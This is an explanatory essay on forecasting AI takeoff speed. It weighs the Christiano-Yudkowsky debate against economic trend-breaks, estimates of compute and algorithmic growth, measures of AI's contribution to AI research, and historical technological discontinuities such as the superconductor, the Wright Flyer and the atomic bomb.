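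If nearly all the machinery was already in place, human evolution is weak evidence that one new ingredient can produce intelligence from nothing. It could still be evidence of a threshold, since chimpanzees share most of the machinery but have had far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world.

Christiano accepted that humans had crossed a threshold but thought they crossed it slowly. In his account, culture overtook biology when the two were improving at about the same speed, and each needed a few hundred thousand years to make much difference. If culture had been improving more slowly, a cleverer successor species would have taken over instead, and if it had been improving faster, a less clever predecessor would have. The takeover would then look sudden only in comparison with the hundreds of millions of years before it. Evolution is only one case, and it is consistent with both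 readings.

### The Sparse World Hypothesis

Yudkowsky also saw sudden gaps in ability among people. He had heard that Steve Jobs could not find a successor at Apple with 90% of his taste in user interfaces, even with almost unlimited money to offer. A successful founder told Yudkowsky that he would gladly pay $100 million for someone who could do 80% of what he did. Yudkowsky had spent years writing essays that he believed would help produce other people like himself, and he judged that this had largely failed.

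Yudkowsky called his explanation the "Sparse World Hypothesis". To become exceptional, a person must pass several thresholds at once before their skills compound, so few people come close to those who are exceptional. Suppose a job needs five independent qualities, each at a level that 1 person in 100 reaches. Only 1 person in 10 billion has all five, so a world of 8 billion people contains 0.8 such people on average. Yudkowsky expected there to be far fewer AGI projects than people, and much larger differences between projects than between people. He argued that if Jobs had no close rival, nobody should assume that the leading AI project will have one.

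But the same arithmetic gives about 2,500 people with all five qualities if 1 person in 20 reaches the required level of each. Whether one of them could do 90% of the original job depends on how sharply performance falls when each quality is a little weaker, which we can't learn by counting people.

Christiano said his view made no prediction about Jobs. He expected progress in a technology to resemble its past progress and that of other technologies, just as he expected future elections to resemble past ones. He considered differences between people a separate subject. Yudkowsky suspected that gradualists decide which subjects should be smooth only after checking which ones were. He compared this to claiming that a coin always lands heads on special occasions, when deciding whether an occasion is special involves looking at the coin.

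Shulman answered more fully that Jobs was an extreme draw from the distribution of chief executives, and that Yudkowsky had picked him for that reason. By ordinary statistics, people who are outstanding in several ways at once should be very rare, and large markets magnify the rewards of being slightly better. Shulman used the same kind of data to forecast technology, and expected leading developers to be months to a few years ahead of their followers. The story about Jobs is also weakly sourced. When Ngo asked for evidence that Jobs had looked hard for someone other than Tim Cook, Yudkowsky said he was relying on his memory of a conversation.

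### What ignorance implies

All these arguments make the future harder to predict, but Christiano wanted to know why that favoured Yudkowsky's forecast over his own. Suppose that a measure of AI ability usually gains two doublings a year, and that a forecaster describes next year's gain with a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on two. A less certain forecaster uses a larger standard deviation:

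| Standard deviation, in doublings | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of no gain or a loss | 0.003% | 2.3% | 16% |
| Chance of at least double the usual gain | 0.003% | 2.3% | 16% |
| Chance of at least five years' usual gain | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.003% |

Greater uncertainty raises the chances of a stall and of an unusually good year equally. Even the least certain of these forecasters puts the chance of a jump of five years or more at only about 1 in 30,000. Fatter tails would raise that figure, but they would also raise the chance of a stall unless the forecaster had some reason to make the distribution lopsided.

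The calculation looks different for the length of a takeoff. Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky gave "less than a month" a lot of probability simply because his distribution was very broad and so many possible lengths are shorter than a month. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the takeoff will last between one hour and ten years. Spreading the probability evenly over the hours gives a takeoff of under a month less than a 1% chance. Spreading it evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that one to ten hours counts as much as one to ten years, gives about 58%. Two forecasters could claim the same ignorance and reach these different answers solely because they assumed different scales.

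Yudkowsky answered "not exactly" when Christiano asked whether this was his view, though he later said that some of his statements only sounded bold. When people insisted that the final phase of AI could not begin in 2022, he replied that it would not surprise him, which he regarded as an expression of ignorance. Refusing to rule something out is reasonable for someone who knows little, but it doesn't make the event likely. As Cotra had pointed out, Yudkowsky was also more confident than Christiano that powerful AGI would come soon, and ignorance can't justify that extra confidence.

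Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the premise that general intelligence has a threshold with a very large gain beyond it. Suppose the least certain forecaster in the table gives that premise a 50% chance and thinks that, if the threshold exists, developers have a 10% chance of reaching it next year. These estimates raise the probability of a five-year jump from 0.003% to about 5%.

Yudkowsky mentioned that the first nuclear reactor crossed a physical threshold of this kind. An hour before it could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could. Let k be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. As long as k is below 1, a single fission leads to an average of 1 / (1 − k) fissions in total, including itself, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Once k exceeds 1, the reaction can keep growing until something stops it. AI would cross a similar threshold if each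 improvement an AI made to itself led, on average, to more than one further improvement.

Progress can still be slow after k passes 1. When k is 1.01, each round is only 1% larger than the last, so doubling takes about 70 rounds, compared with one round when k is 2. If k rises slowly and each round lasts a month, people will have several years of warning. A sudden takeoff requires k to jump well above 1 or the rounds to be very short.

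Cotra described the disagreement in much the same way. She asked how long an AI would need to reach superintelligence without human help. For a system that can't do it at all, the time is infinite. She thought Yudkowsky expected this time to drop from infinity to a fairly small number, while Christiano expected it to drop to a large number and then keep falling. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement.

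Yudkowsky expected a small number because he thought an incomplete general intelligence would be nearly useless. He said that having 95% of the technology needed to build artificial bacteria does not give someone even 10% of the impact of having the bacteria. One reader of the transcript compared his AGI to a locomotive missing a vital part. People can push it at 1 km/h, and once they fit the part, it accelerates to 100 km/h. Another objected that the first real steam engines were weak and wasteful, and that a series of inventors had to improve them before they could move their own weight.

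The two men also judged the AI of 2021 differently. Yudkowsky thought AGI would need at least one and perhaps as many as four more big insights, whereas Christiano did not feel that GPT-3 lacked any "core of generality". Yudkowsky suggested it would count in his favour if systems like GPT-3 stopped improving and needed a new architecture to get much further. Christiano thought that counting any innovation at all as evidence for Yudkowsky's view would set the bar too low, because OpenAI had already made small changes to the design between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

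## The case for modelling the causes of a trend

Some forecasters think a trend line that has stayed straight for years gives little reason to expect more of the same until someone can explain what kept it straight and how long that can last. Their standard example comes from economics, where a curve that fit the data well failed while governments were relying on it.

### The Phillips curve

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips plotted British unemployment against wage growth from 1861 to 1957. Wages rose faster when unemployment was low, and one curve described nearly a century of data fairly well. Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow soon drew a similar curve for American prices. Many economists took it to mean that a government could choose less unemployment by accepting more inflation. The 1960s seemed to confirm this, as American unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969 while inflation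 rose from about 1% to 5.5%.

Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps objected in 1967 and 1968, when the curve still fitted. They asked why inflation should reduce unemployment at all. Workers agree to wages with some expected rate of inflation in mind, so employers gain from hiring more people only if prices rise faster than the workers expected. In its simplest form, the theory is

inflation = expected inflation + b × (u* − u),

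where u is the unemployment rate, u* is the rate at which inflation holds steady, and b is a positive number. Let b be 1 and u* be 5%, and suppose that people expect last year's inflation to continue. Inflation starts at 2%. If the government pushes unemployment down to 4%, inflation rises to 3% in the first year, just as the curve predicts. But people then expect 3%, so another year of 4% unemployment brings 4% inflation, and the year after that brings 5%. When the government gives up and unemployment returns to 5%, inflation stays at its new, higher level.

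In 1975 the United States had 8.5% unemployment and 9.1% inflation, both worse than in any year of the 1960s. A jump in oil prices caused part of this, so the theory doesn't explain all of it. Still, the old curve had depended on people expecting low inflation, and policies based on the curve changed what they expected.

Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the numbers in a fitted economic model reflect how people behave under current policies. When a policy changes, people change their behaviour, so a model fitted to the old data can't reliably predict what the new policy will do.

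A commenter on the 2021 conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky used the Phillips curve to argue against gradualism. He considered the Lucas critique the standard case against views like Christiano's, because observed relations break down when the underlying factors change. The example also sets a high standard for critics of trends, since Friedman and Phelps identified the variable missing from a specific curve and predicted how the curve would fail. Yudkowsky had not done this for AI.

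In reply, Shah limited the gradualist claim to measures that people work hard to improve. The commenter welcomed this version because he immediately thought of a case where he would bet against it. He expected a sudden jump in how long scientists can make mice live, because he thought the major diseases of ageing share one underlying cause and that treating it would treat them all. If success depended on fixing that one cause, even heavy effort would not produce steady progress.

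If Shah is right that a trend continues only while the effort behind it stays on trend, then anyone who extrapolates the trend is also forecasting that effort.

### What drives AI progress

Forecasters usually combine AI's main drivers into "effective computation", which is the computation used in training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency triples when developers can reach the same ability with a third of the computation. Training computation depends on how much developers spend, how much computation each dollar buys, and whether they can get enough chips and electricity.

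Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of how fast these drivers grow, many of them from Epoch AI:

| Driver | Growth per year | Possible limits |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | 4 to 5 times | Money, chips, power |
| Total computing capacity of AI chips | 3.3 times | Factories, power |
| Staff of leading developers | 2 to 3 times | Skilled people, money |
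| Revenue of leading developers | About 3 times | Demand |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.5 to 10 times | Ideas, data, computation for experiments |

The training figure covers 2010 to 2024, and data since then are scarce. If it still holds, the largest training runs are using a growing share of the world's chips, so their growth must eventually slow to match that of the total chip supply.

The money available limits how long computing capacity can keep growing at its current rate. If capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year while each dollar buys 40% more computation every year, spending has to grow about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, an industry spending $500 billion a year would be spending about $36 trillion a year five years later, roughly 30% of the world's current annual output. Growth in computing power must slow before then unless chips become cheaper much faster or AI makes the world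 economy much larger.

Access to power and land depends on local politics as well as engineering. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also note that leading developers fund most of their spending with money from investors, whose decisions depend on how much progress they expect. AI forecasting therefore faces a version of Lucas's problem, because the trend attracts the investment that sustains it. If investors lose confidence in the trend, progress is likely to slow.

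Anthropic has considered a future in which energy or chip shortages stall progress. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the company thinks this unlikely because progress has not visibly flattened so far. A causal forecaster would find that reason weak, because a power shortage in 2029 would not affect test scores in 2026. They would look for signs of it in power contracts and chip orders instead.

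### When computing power slows

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide the numbers for a worked example. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale on which the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Among models built by the same recipe, capability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation:

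C = k ln F + b,

where C is capability, F is training computation, k is about 0.168, and b rises as algorithms improve. Take training computation to grow 4.5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency to grow 6 times, which is their central estimate. Effective computation then grows 27 times a year, and capability gains 0.168 × ln 27 ≈ 0.55 units, the same as the observed trend.

If the growth rate of effective computation halves, it grows by only √27, or about 5.2 times a year, and capability gains about 0.28 units. Ho and colleagues also found that one unit of capability corresponds to a 40-fold increase in METR's time horizon, which translates the slowdown into task lengths:

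| Years after the slowdown begins | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gained on the old trend | 0.55 | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.20 |
| Capability gained after growth halves | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 1.10 |
| Time horizon multiplied by, on the old trend | 7.6 | 58 | 440 | 3,350 |
| Time horizon multiplied by, after growth halves | 2.8 | 7.6 | 21 | 58 |

Effective computation still grows exponentially on the slower path, so the capability line stays straight but becomes half as steep. Each milestone takes twice as long to reach, so the delay keeps growing, and after four years someone who extended the old line would overestimate the time horizon by a factor of 58. If effective computation instead rose by the same amount every year, the capability line would flatten.

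The example assumes that algorithmic progress slows along with computing power. If the growth rate of training computation halved but algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, capability would still gain about 0.43 units. The size of the slowdown therefore depends on whether algorithms can keep improving without ever-increasing computation, which researchers don't know. Even the current rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain, because Ho and colleagues estimate it as the improvement that extra computation does not explain. Their estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold a year, depending on which family of models they use to set k.

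Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give a reason to expect the larger slowdown. They assume that researchers find better algorithms mainly by running experiments, which also use computation. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency then grows in proportion to the computation available for experiments. If developers split their computation between training and experiments in a constant ratio, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of total computation. Halving the growth rate of computation would therefore lengthen a doubling time of seven months to fourteen. When they included human researchers as a separate input, the same halving still reduced the horizon's growth rate by about 45%.

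They checked part of this theory on two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. A single slope relating the logarithms of time horizon and training computation explained about 91% of the variation within the groups they compared. The relationship levelled off slightly at the top, and they don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

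Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Delays are longer for more distant milestones because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. When the researchers let the returns to computation decline, as they might given the levelling-off, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

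These dates are based on the seven-month doubling time that METR measured for 2019 to 2025. Ho and colleagues note signs that it had shortened to about four months in 2024. With faster progress before 2028, AI would reach more milestones before any slowdown starts, so the delays would be shorter than the forecast implies.

A model of a trend's causes can also leave out an important one. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line extrapolation made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, because developers then introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A forecaster who had tracked chips, spending and past algorithmic progress would probably have missed the change as well.

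### How a smooth process changes pace

Whitfill and colleagues deliberately leave out the automation of AI research, which could speed up progress more than any other driver. It can bend a trend sharply upward without any sudden invention.

Christiano's sketch of a takeoff, in which successive doublings take 1 year, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, shows how extrapolation can miss an acceleration. A quantity that starts at 1 reaches 4 after two years. Extending the growth rate of those two years gives a forecast of about 6.7 at month 33, but on Christiano's path the quantity has reached 16 by then. The forecast is less than half the true figure even though the quantity grew without any jumps.

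A commenter on the 2021 conversation thought that Christiano and Yudkowsky had overlooked the abrupt transitions that continuous processes often contain. He wrote that one seemed to be defending continuous change and the other discrete events. Water heated steadily, for example, gets hotter until it boils, then stays at the same temperature while it turns to steam. Christiano replied that he usually worked with models of this kind, in which growth changes from exponential to hyperbolic as AI takes over from people.

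Let A be the level of AI technology, and suppose that human researchers alone would double it every year. AI adds to the growth rate in proportion to its own level, and at the start it contributes a thousandth as much as people do:

growth rate of A = h × (1 + A/1000),

where h is the growth rate that people achieve alone.

| Year | 0 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1 | 32 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 724 |
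| People and AI | 1 | 33 | 147 | 344 | 1,047 | 2,615 |

The same equation holds throughout. For the first five years the two paths differ by about 3%, which no benchmark could reliably detect. When A reaches 1,000, AI contributes as much as people and technology is doubling every six months. When A reaches 3,000, technology is doubling every three months. In year 5, a forecaster who had only the chart would have little warning, but one who had measured AI's contribution to research would have seen it rise from 0.1% to 3% of the human contribution.

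But the equation assumes that improvements never become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues point out that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. AI's help has to outweigh that difficulty, or growth will settle back down.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic has made the most direct attempt to measure AI's share of the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company rates its research and development on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026 Anthropic put 26% of its work at that level, up from less than 1% in February. It found no area in which its model Claude worked fully autonomously.

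These ratings come from internal records such as Slack messages, and the company uses AI to help produce them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of letting AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The share of work that AI leads also does not show how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, all the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. AI help with the remaining tasks would increase the speed-up.

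Anthropic estimates in its August Risk Report that AI has made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic staff had earlier reported a roughly fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that figure. Its best guess, with low confidence, is that AI helped about as much as making every employee work 1.55 times as fast.

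OpenAI's researchers are also using far more AI. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At that rate, a researcher would spend $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI presumably expects to benefit from this spending, but spending is an input to research and doesn't show how fast researchers are making discoveries.

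Cunningham and colleagues try to work out how large the effect must be before progress accelerates without any further growth in staff or computing power. They follow a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% increase in research effort, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. c is how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency, and e is how much research effort rises with capability. They estimate r as about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues on a different scale, and where c is about 6.5. So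 e must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. If Anthropic's staff really became four times as productive over those 16 points, productivity rose about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Using Redwood Research's figure of 1.55 times, the gain would be less than 3% per point.

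The conclusion is sensitive to r, however. The threefold yearly growth that Cunningham and colleagues assume for algorithms comes from a study of pretraining alone, the first stage of a model's training. Other estimates they cite are 1.5 to 2.5 times a year for pretraining, and 3.5 and 10 times for the whole development process. Slower growth would raise the threshold. Putting higher figures into their formula, with research effort still tripling every year, lowers it:

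| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 6 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra research effort needed per index point | 15% | 9% | 7% |

At 6 times a year, the staff's estimate is close to the threshold, and at 10 times it exceeds it. Redwood Research's estimate is well below the threshold in every column. The threshold would rise again if research effort has been growing faster than threefold. That is likely, since OpenAI says the share of its research computation going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Because the inputs are so uncertain, the calculation is more useful for identifying which quantities to measure than for determining whether the loop is strong enough.

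The paper's formulas also allow a check without staff surveys. If a developer divides its budget sensibly, AI's share of research spending should roughly match its share of the contribution to research. Using older data on how far better models can replace larger numbers of AI workers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one index point is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more AI workers. At those values, developers would have to spend between half and all of their research budget on running AI workers to get a 15% gain in total research effort. They probably spend far less, although no company publishes the figure.

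The average also doesn't show the trend in e itself. Cunningham and colleagues think that each point of capability now adds more to research than it used to, so a loop that was too weak over the past two years could become strong enough. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd likewise judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. He suggests watching the price of computing power. If algorithms are improving quickly compared with the supply of chips, each chip can do more valuable work, so the price should rise.

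An acceleration could also start and then fade. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make the whole about 1.8 times as fast, and no further improvement to it could make the whole more than twice as fast. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become such a bottleneck at Anthropic. Experiments may be another, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 was used for work other than the final training of its models.

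*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI to a robot in an orchard that quickly picks the low-hanging fruit and leaves the rest to people. METR tested AI agents on a similar problem, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements by the contest's participants had together made training 33 times faster, and each additional 1% gain had taken roughly 16 hours of human work. METR gave six AI models the already highly optimised program and up to $10,000 each to improve it, and they made only small contributions.

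That test covers one small program where most of the easy gains had already been made, so it can't rule out faster progress on newer problems. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the paper's calibration very loose. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

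## How often technologies have departed from their trends

Christiano and Yudkowsky traded examples from the history of technology, but a handful of examples can't show how common sudden jumps are. That requires choosing a set of technologies, measuring their progress and counting the jumps. AI Impacts did this, while J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond measured how far ordinary extrapolations miss.

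### Counting jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially revised in 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to deaths from syphilis. According to the group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They then looked for historical data on measures that each suggested technology might have changed.

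At each point in a record they worked out the earlier rate of progress, which they usually treated as linear or exponential. They then calculated

size of jump = (progress since the last point / earlier yearly rate) − years since the last point.

In the researchers' example, a measure had been growing by 2 units a year, then rose from 600 to 800 in five years. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it reached 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with a well-defined trend and wasn't another irregular point in noisy data.

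Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had a large one. Twelve had a jump that was both large and robust. Ten events account for all of these:

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
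| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
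| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these events mattered much less than their size in years suggests. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the *Great Eastern* as about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It ran at a loss for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about four decades. The 1858 transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. A ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Penicillin was an important advance, but it didn't cause a jump of even ten years' progress in reducing American deaths from syphilis.

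### The superconductor of 1987

A superconductor is a material that conducts electricity without resistance below a threshold temperature. The first one, discovered in 1911, had a threshold of 4.2 kelvin, or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. By 1986 the highest known threshold was around 30 kelvin. In 1987 researchers found a compound with a threshold above 90 kelvin.

AI Impacts puts the earlier rate of progress at 0.41 kelvin a year. At that rate, a rise of 60 kelvin would take about 146 years, but it took one. Using more exact temperatures, the group calculates a jump of 140 years. The jump is smaller if an analyst treats the earlier trend as exponential. The temperature had multiplied by about seven in 75 years, or 2.7% a year, and at that pace another threefold rise would take about 42 years. That makes the jump 41 years, which is still a clear surprise but no longer large by AI Impacts'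 definition.

The size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump depends even more on which curve the analyst fits. The jump falls from 400 years to 11 or 13 if the curve is a hyperbola fitted to the size of earlier warships. That hyperbola also implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, so it would have predicted later ship sizes badly.

After its jump, the record temperature for superconductors kept rising at about 5.7 kelvin a year, 14 times the old rate. Grace found sharp changes of pace in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds up, a forecaster who has just failed to predict a jump should not assume that progress will return to its old rate.

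In this case, relying on a causal model would have misled a forecaster about as badly as the trend did. Physicists had a Nobel-winning theory of superconductivity, which they took to mean that no material could superconduct above about 30 kelvin.

### How rare jumps are

The trends in the sample averaged one large, robust jump per thousand years of record. At that rate, a given trend has about a 1% chance of such a jump in any decade, and someone following a hundred trends should see about one per decade. This probably understates the modern rate, because some records include thousands of years with hardly any data, and most of the jumps happened after 1800. Counting by data points instead of years avoids part of this problem, and about 1.4% of new points were large, robust jumps.

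Those few jumps contributed about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. Christiano can fairly say that the next data point will almost certainly not be a jump, but Yudkowsky can reply that a forecaster who never expects one will miss that share of the progress.

Both figures come from a sample that AI Impacts picked partly because the trends looked likely to contain jumps. The group therefore treats the figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, though it studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps at other times. It also counted only progress that ran ahead of the trend. The figures therefore exclude stalls such as the nearly four thousand years in which nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid, even though an extrapolation from the age of the pyramids would have failed over that period.

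Shah had limited the gradualist claim to measures that people work hard to improve, and the sample gives this some support. Sixteen of the measures were features of products, such as the size of a ship or a gun's rate of fire, and these averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the less robust ones, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. A single rich or eccentric buyer can have an enormous ship built by sacrificing its other qualities, but would find it much harder to sharply lower the cost of shipping. The energy of particle accelerators and the capacity of telecommunications had no jumps of ten years. But AI Impacts did not measure how much effort went into each trend, and Grace lists the influence of effort as an open question.

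### How far ordinary forecasts miss

A forecast can be badly wrong even if the trend never jumps. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data available at a past date and comparing it with what happened. This answers Yudkowsky's complaint about lines that people draw afterwards, because each forecast uses only data from before the outcome.

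Their model is a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change and nₜ is that year's random shock, with standard deviation K. The usual way of fitting a trend assumes that costs return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk they don't, and each later year starts from wherever the last one ended.

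A forecaster who has seen m yearly changes estimates the drift as their average. This estimate is off by the average of the m past shocks, which has variance K²/m. A forecast τ years ahead multiplies that mistake by τ, so it contributes τ²K²/m to the variance of the error. The τ shocks still to come contribute τK². Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the two parts add up:

variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

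The square root gives the typical error, here in multiples of K:

| Years ahead | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With 5 past changes | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 10 |
| With 20 past changes | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| With the drift known exactly | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

If K is 0.1, so that costs typically stray about 10% a year from their trend, a five-year forecast based on five yearly changes has a typical error of 0.32 in the natural log of cost. This means the true cost will be within a factor of about 1.4 of the forecast roughly two times in three. When a forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back, uncertainty about the slope contributes as much error as all the future shocks together, and it contributes more in longer forecasts.

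The real errors are larger than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, forecasters don't know K and have to estimate it from the same few changes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up study, allows for this by multiplying the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of changes. With five changes, the squared error doubles, so the typical errors at one and five years become about 1.5 and 4.5 times the estimated K. Second, shocks tend to persist, with one good year following another, so they accumulate faster than independent shocks would. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for enough persistence, their formula fitted the observed errors well across technologies and time spans.

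In "How predictable is technological progress?" (2016), Farmer and Lafond did not try to predict breaks in trend, but the breaks in their data still count towards their forecast errors. They concluded that breaks are neither large enough nor common enough to make forecasting useless. For solar panels, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be at least as high as in 2013.

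The 53 technologies may be an unusually steady group, since a technology that fails early leaves no long record of costs. The model also assumes normally distributed noise, which gives almost no probability to the events that AI Impacts collected. If the drift is the same size as K, the standard deviation of the noise, a jump worth a hundred years of progress is about 100 standard deviations. The method is therefore good evidence about typical yearly forecast errors but poor evidence about the chance of another jump like the atomic bomb.

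A comparison of coal, nuclear and solar power shows how much a technology's own record can improve a forecast, because an average across energy technologies would have been wrong about all three. After inflation, coal cost about the same in 2013 as in 1890. Electricity from American nuclear plants had become two or three times as expensive, while the price of a watt of solar capacity had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 since 1956.

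Wright's law attributes falling costs to experience instead of time, and says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* compared it with simple extrapolation over time and found only a slight improvement. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. This is expected while production grows exponentially, because Wright's law then also gives a straight line over time on a logarithmic scale. Production data becomes useful when production departs from its exponential trend.

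### The Wright Flyer

Yudkowsky's favourite example from aviation was that the Wright brothers' prototypes before the 1903 Flyer didn't fly under power at all, rather than flying 80% slower. Gradualists answered that aircraft took decades to matter. The speed records show where the jump was.

The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour. According to Grace, the fastest ocean liners averaged that speed by 1909, so a Flyer able to cross the Atlantic in 1903 would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Airspeed records then made only one jump of more than ten years' progress, a 19-year jump in 1956. But the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

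Range explains the difference. Aircraft had been getting faster for 16 years, but their speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. The longest flight of 1903 covered about 850 feet, so the range had doubled about 13 times by 1919. A forecaster could have seen the jump coming by plotting the speed and range of aircraft, but not by plotting Atlantic crossings alone. Grace makes the same point about the intercontinental missile, since rockets had to reach very high speeds before they could cross an ocean.

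This supports Christiano in that there was a trend people could have followed, but only if they had thought to follow it. In 1903 aircraft were a curiosity with a range measured in feet, and shipping companies had little reason to track it.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the takeoff debate, counts the first powered flight as a discontinuity. It attributes the jump mainly to the tiny share of the world's research that went into flying, and partly to the lack of useful stages between gliding and powered flight. It contrasts this with guns, which were at first worse than crossbows and improved through many separate inventions over several centuries. If neglect was the main cause of the jump in aviation, the precedent has little bearing on a field as well funded as AI. A lack of intermediate stages could still matter, because more funding can't produce a partly working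 version if none is possible.

### The atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for Yudkowsky's position. Grace's *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) notes that by 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The best explosive of 1945 was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 the figure was 5 million. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* fitted the earlier trend in several ways, and in each case the jump equaled at least 3,000 years of progress on that trend.

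In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano conceded that the arguments for a discontinuity in this case were "much stronger than any other technology". There are only a few ways to store energy, and none falls in the huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy. It is also hard to build a weak, cheap nuclear bomb as a first product, because a chain reaction either sustains itself or fizzles. He therefore thought that the gradualist view made no strong prediction about the bomb. This means the bomb does not count against the view, but also that gradualists have to check the physics, or the equivalent constraints in another field, before they rely on the base rate.

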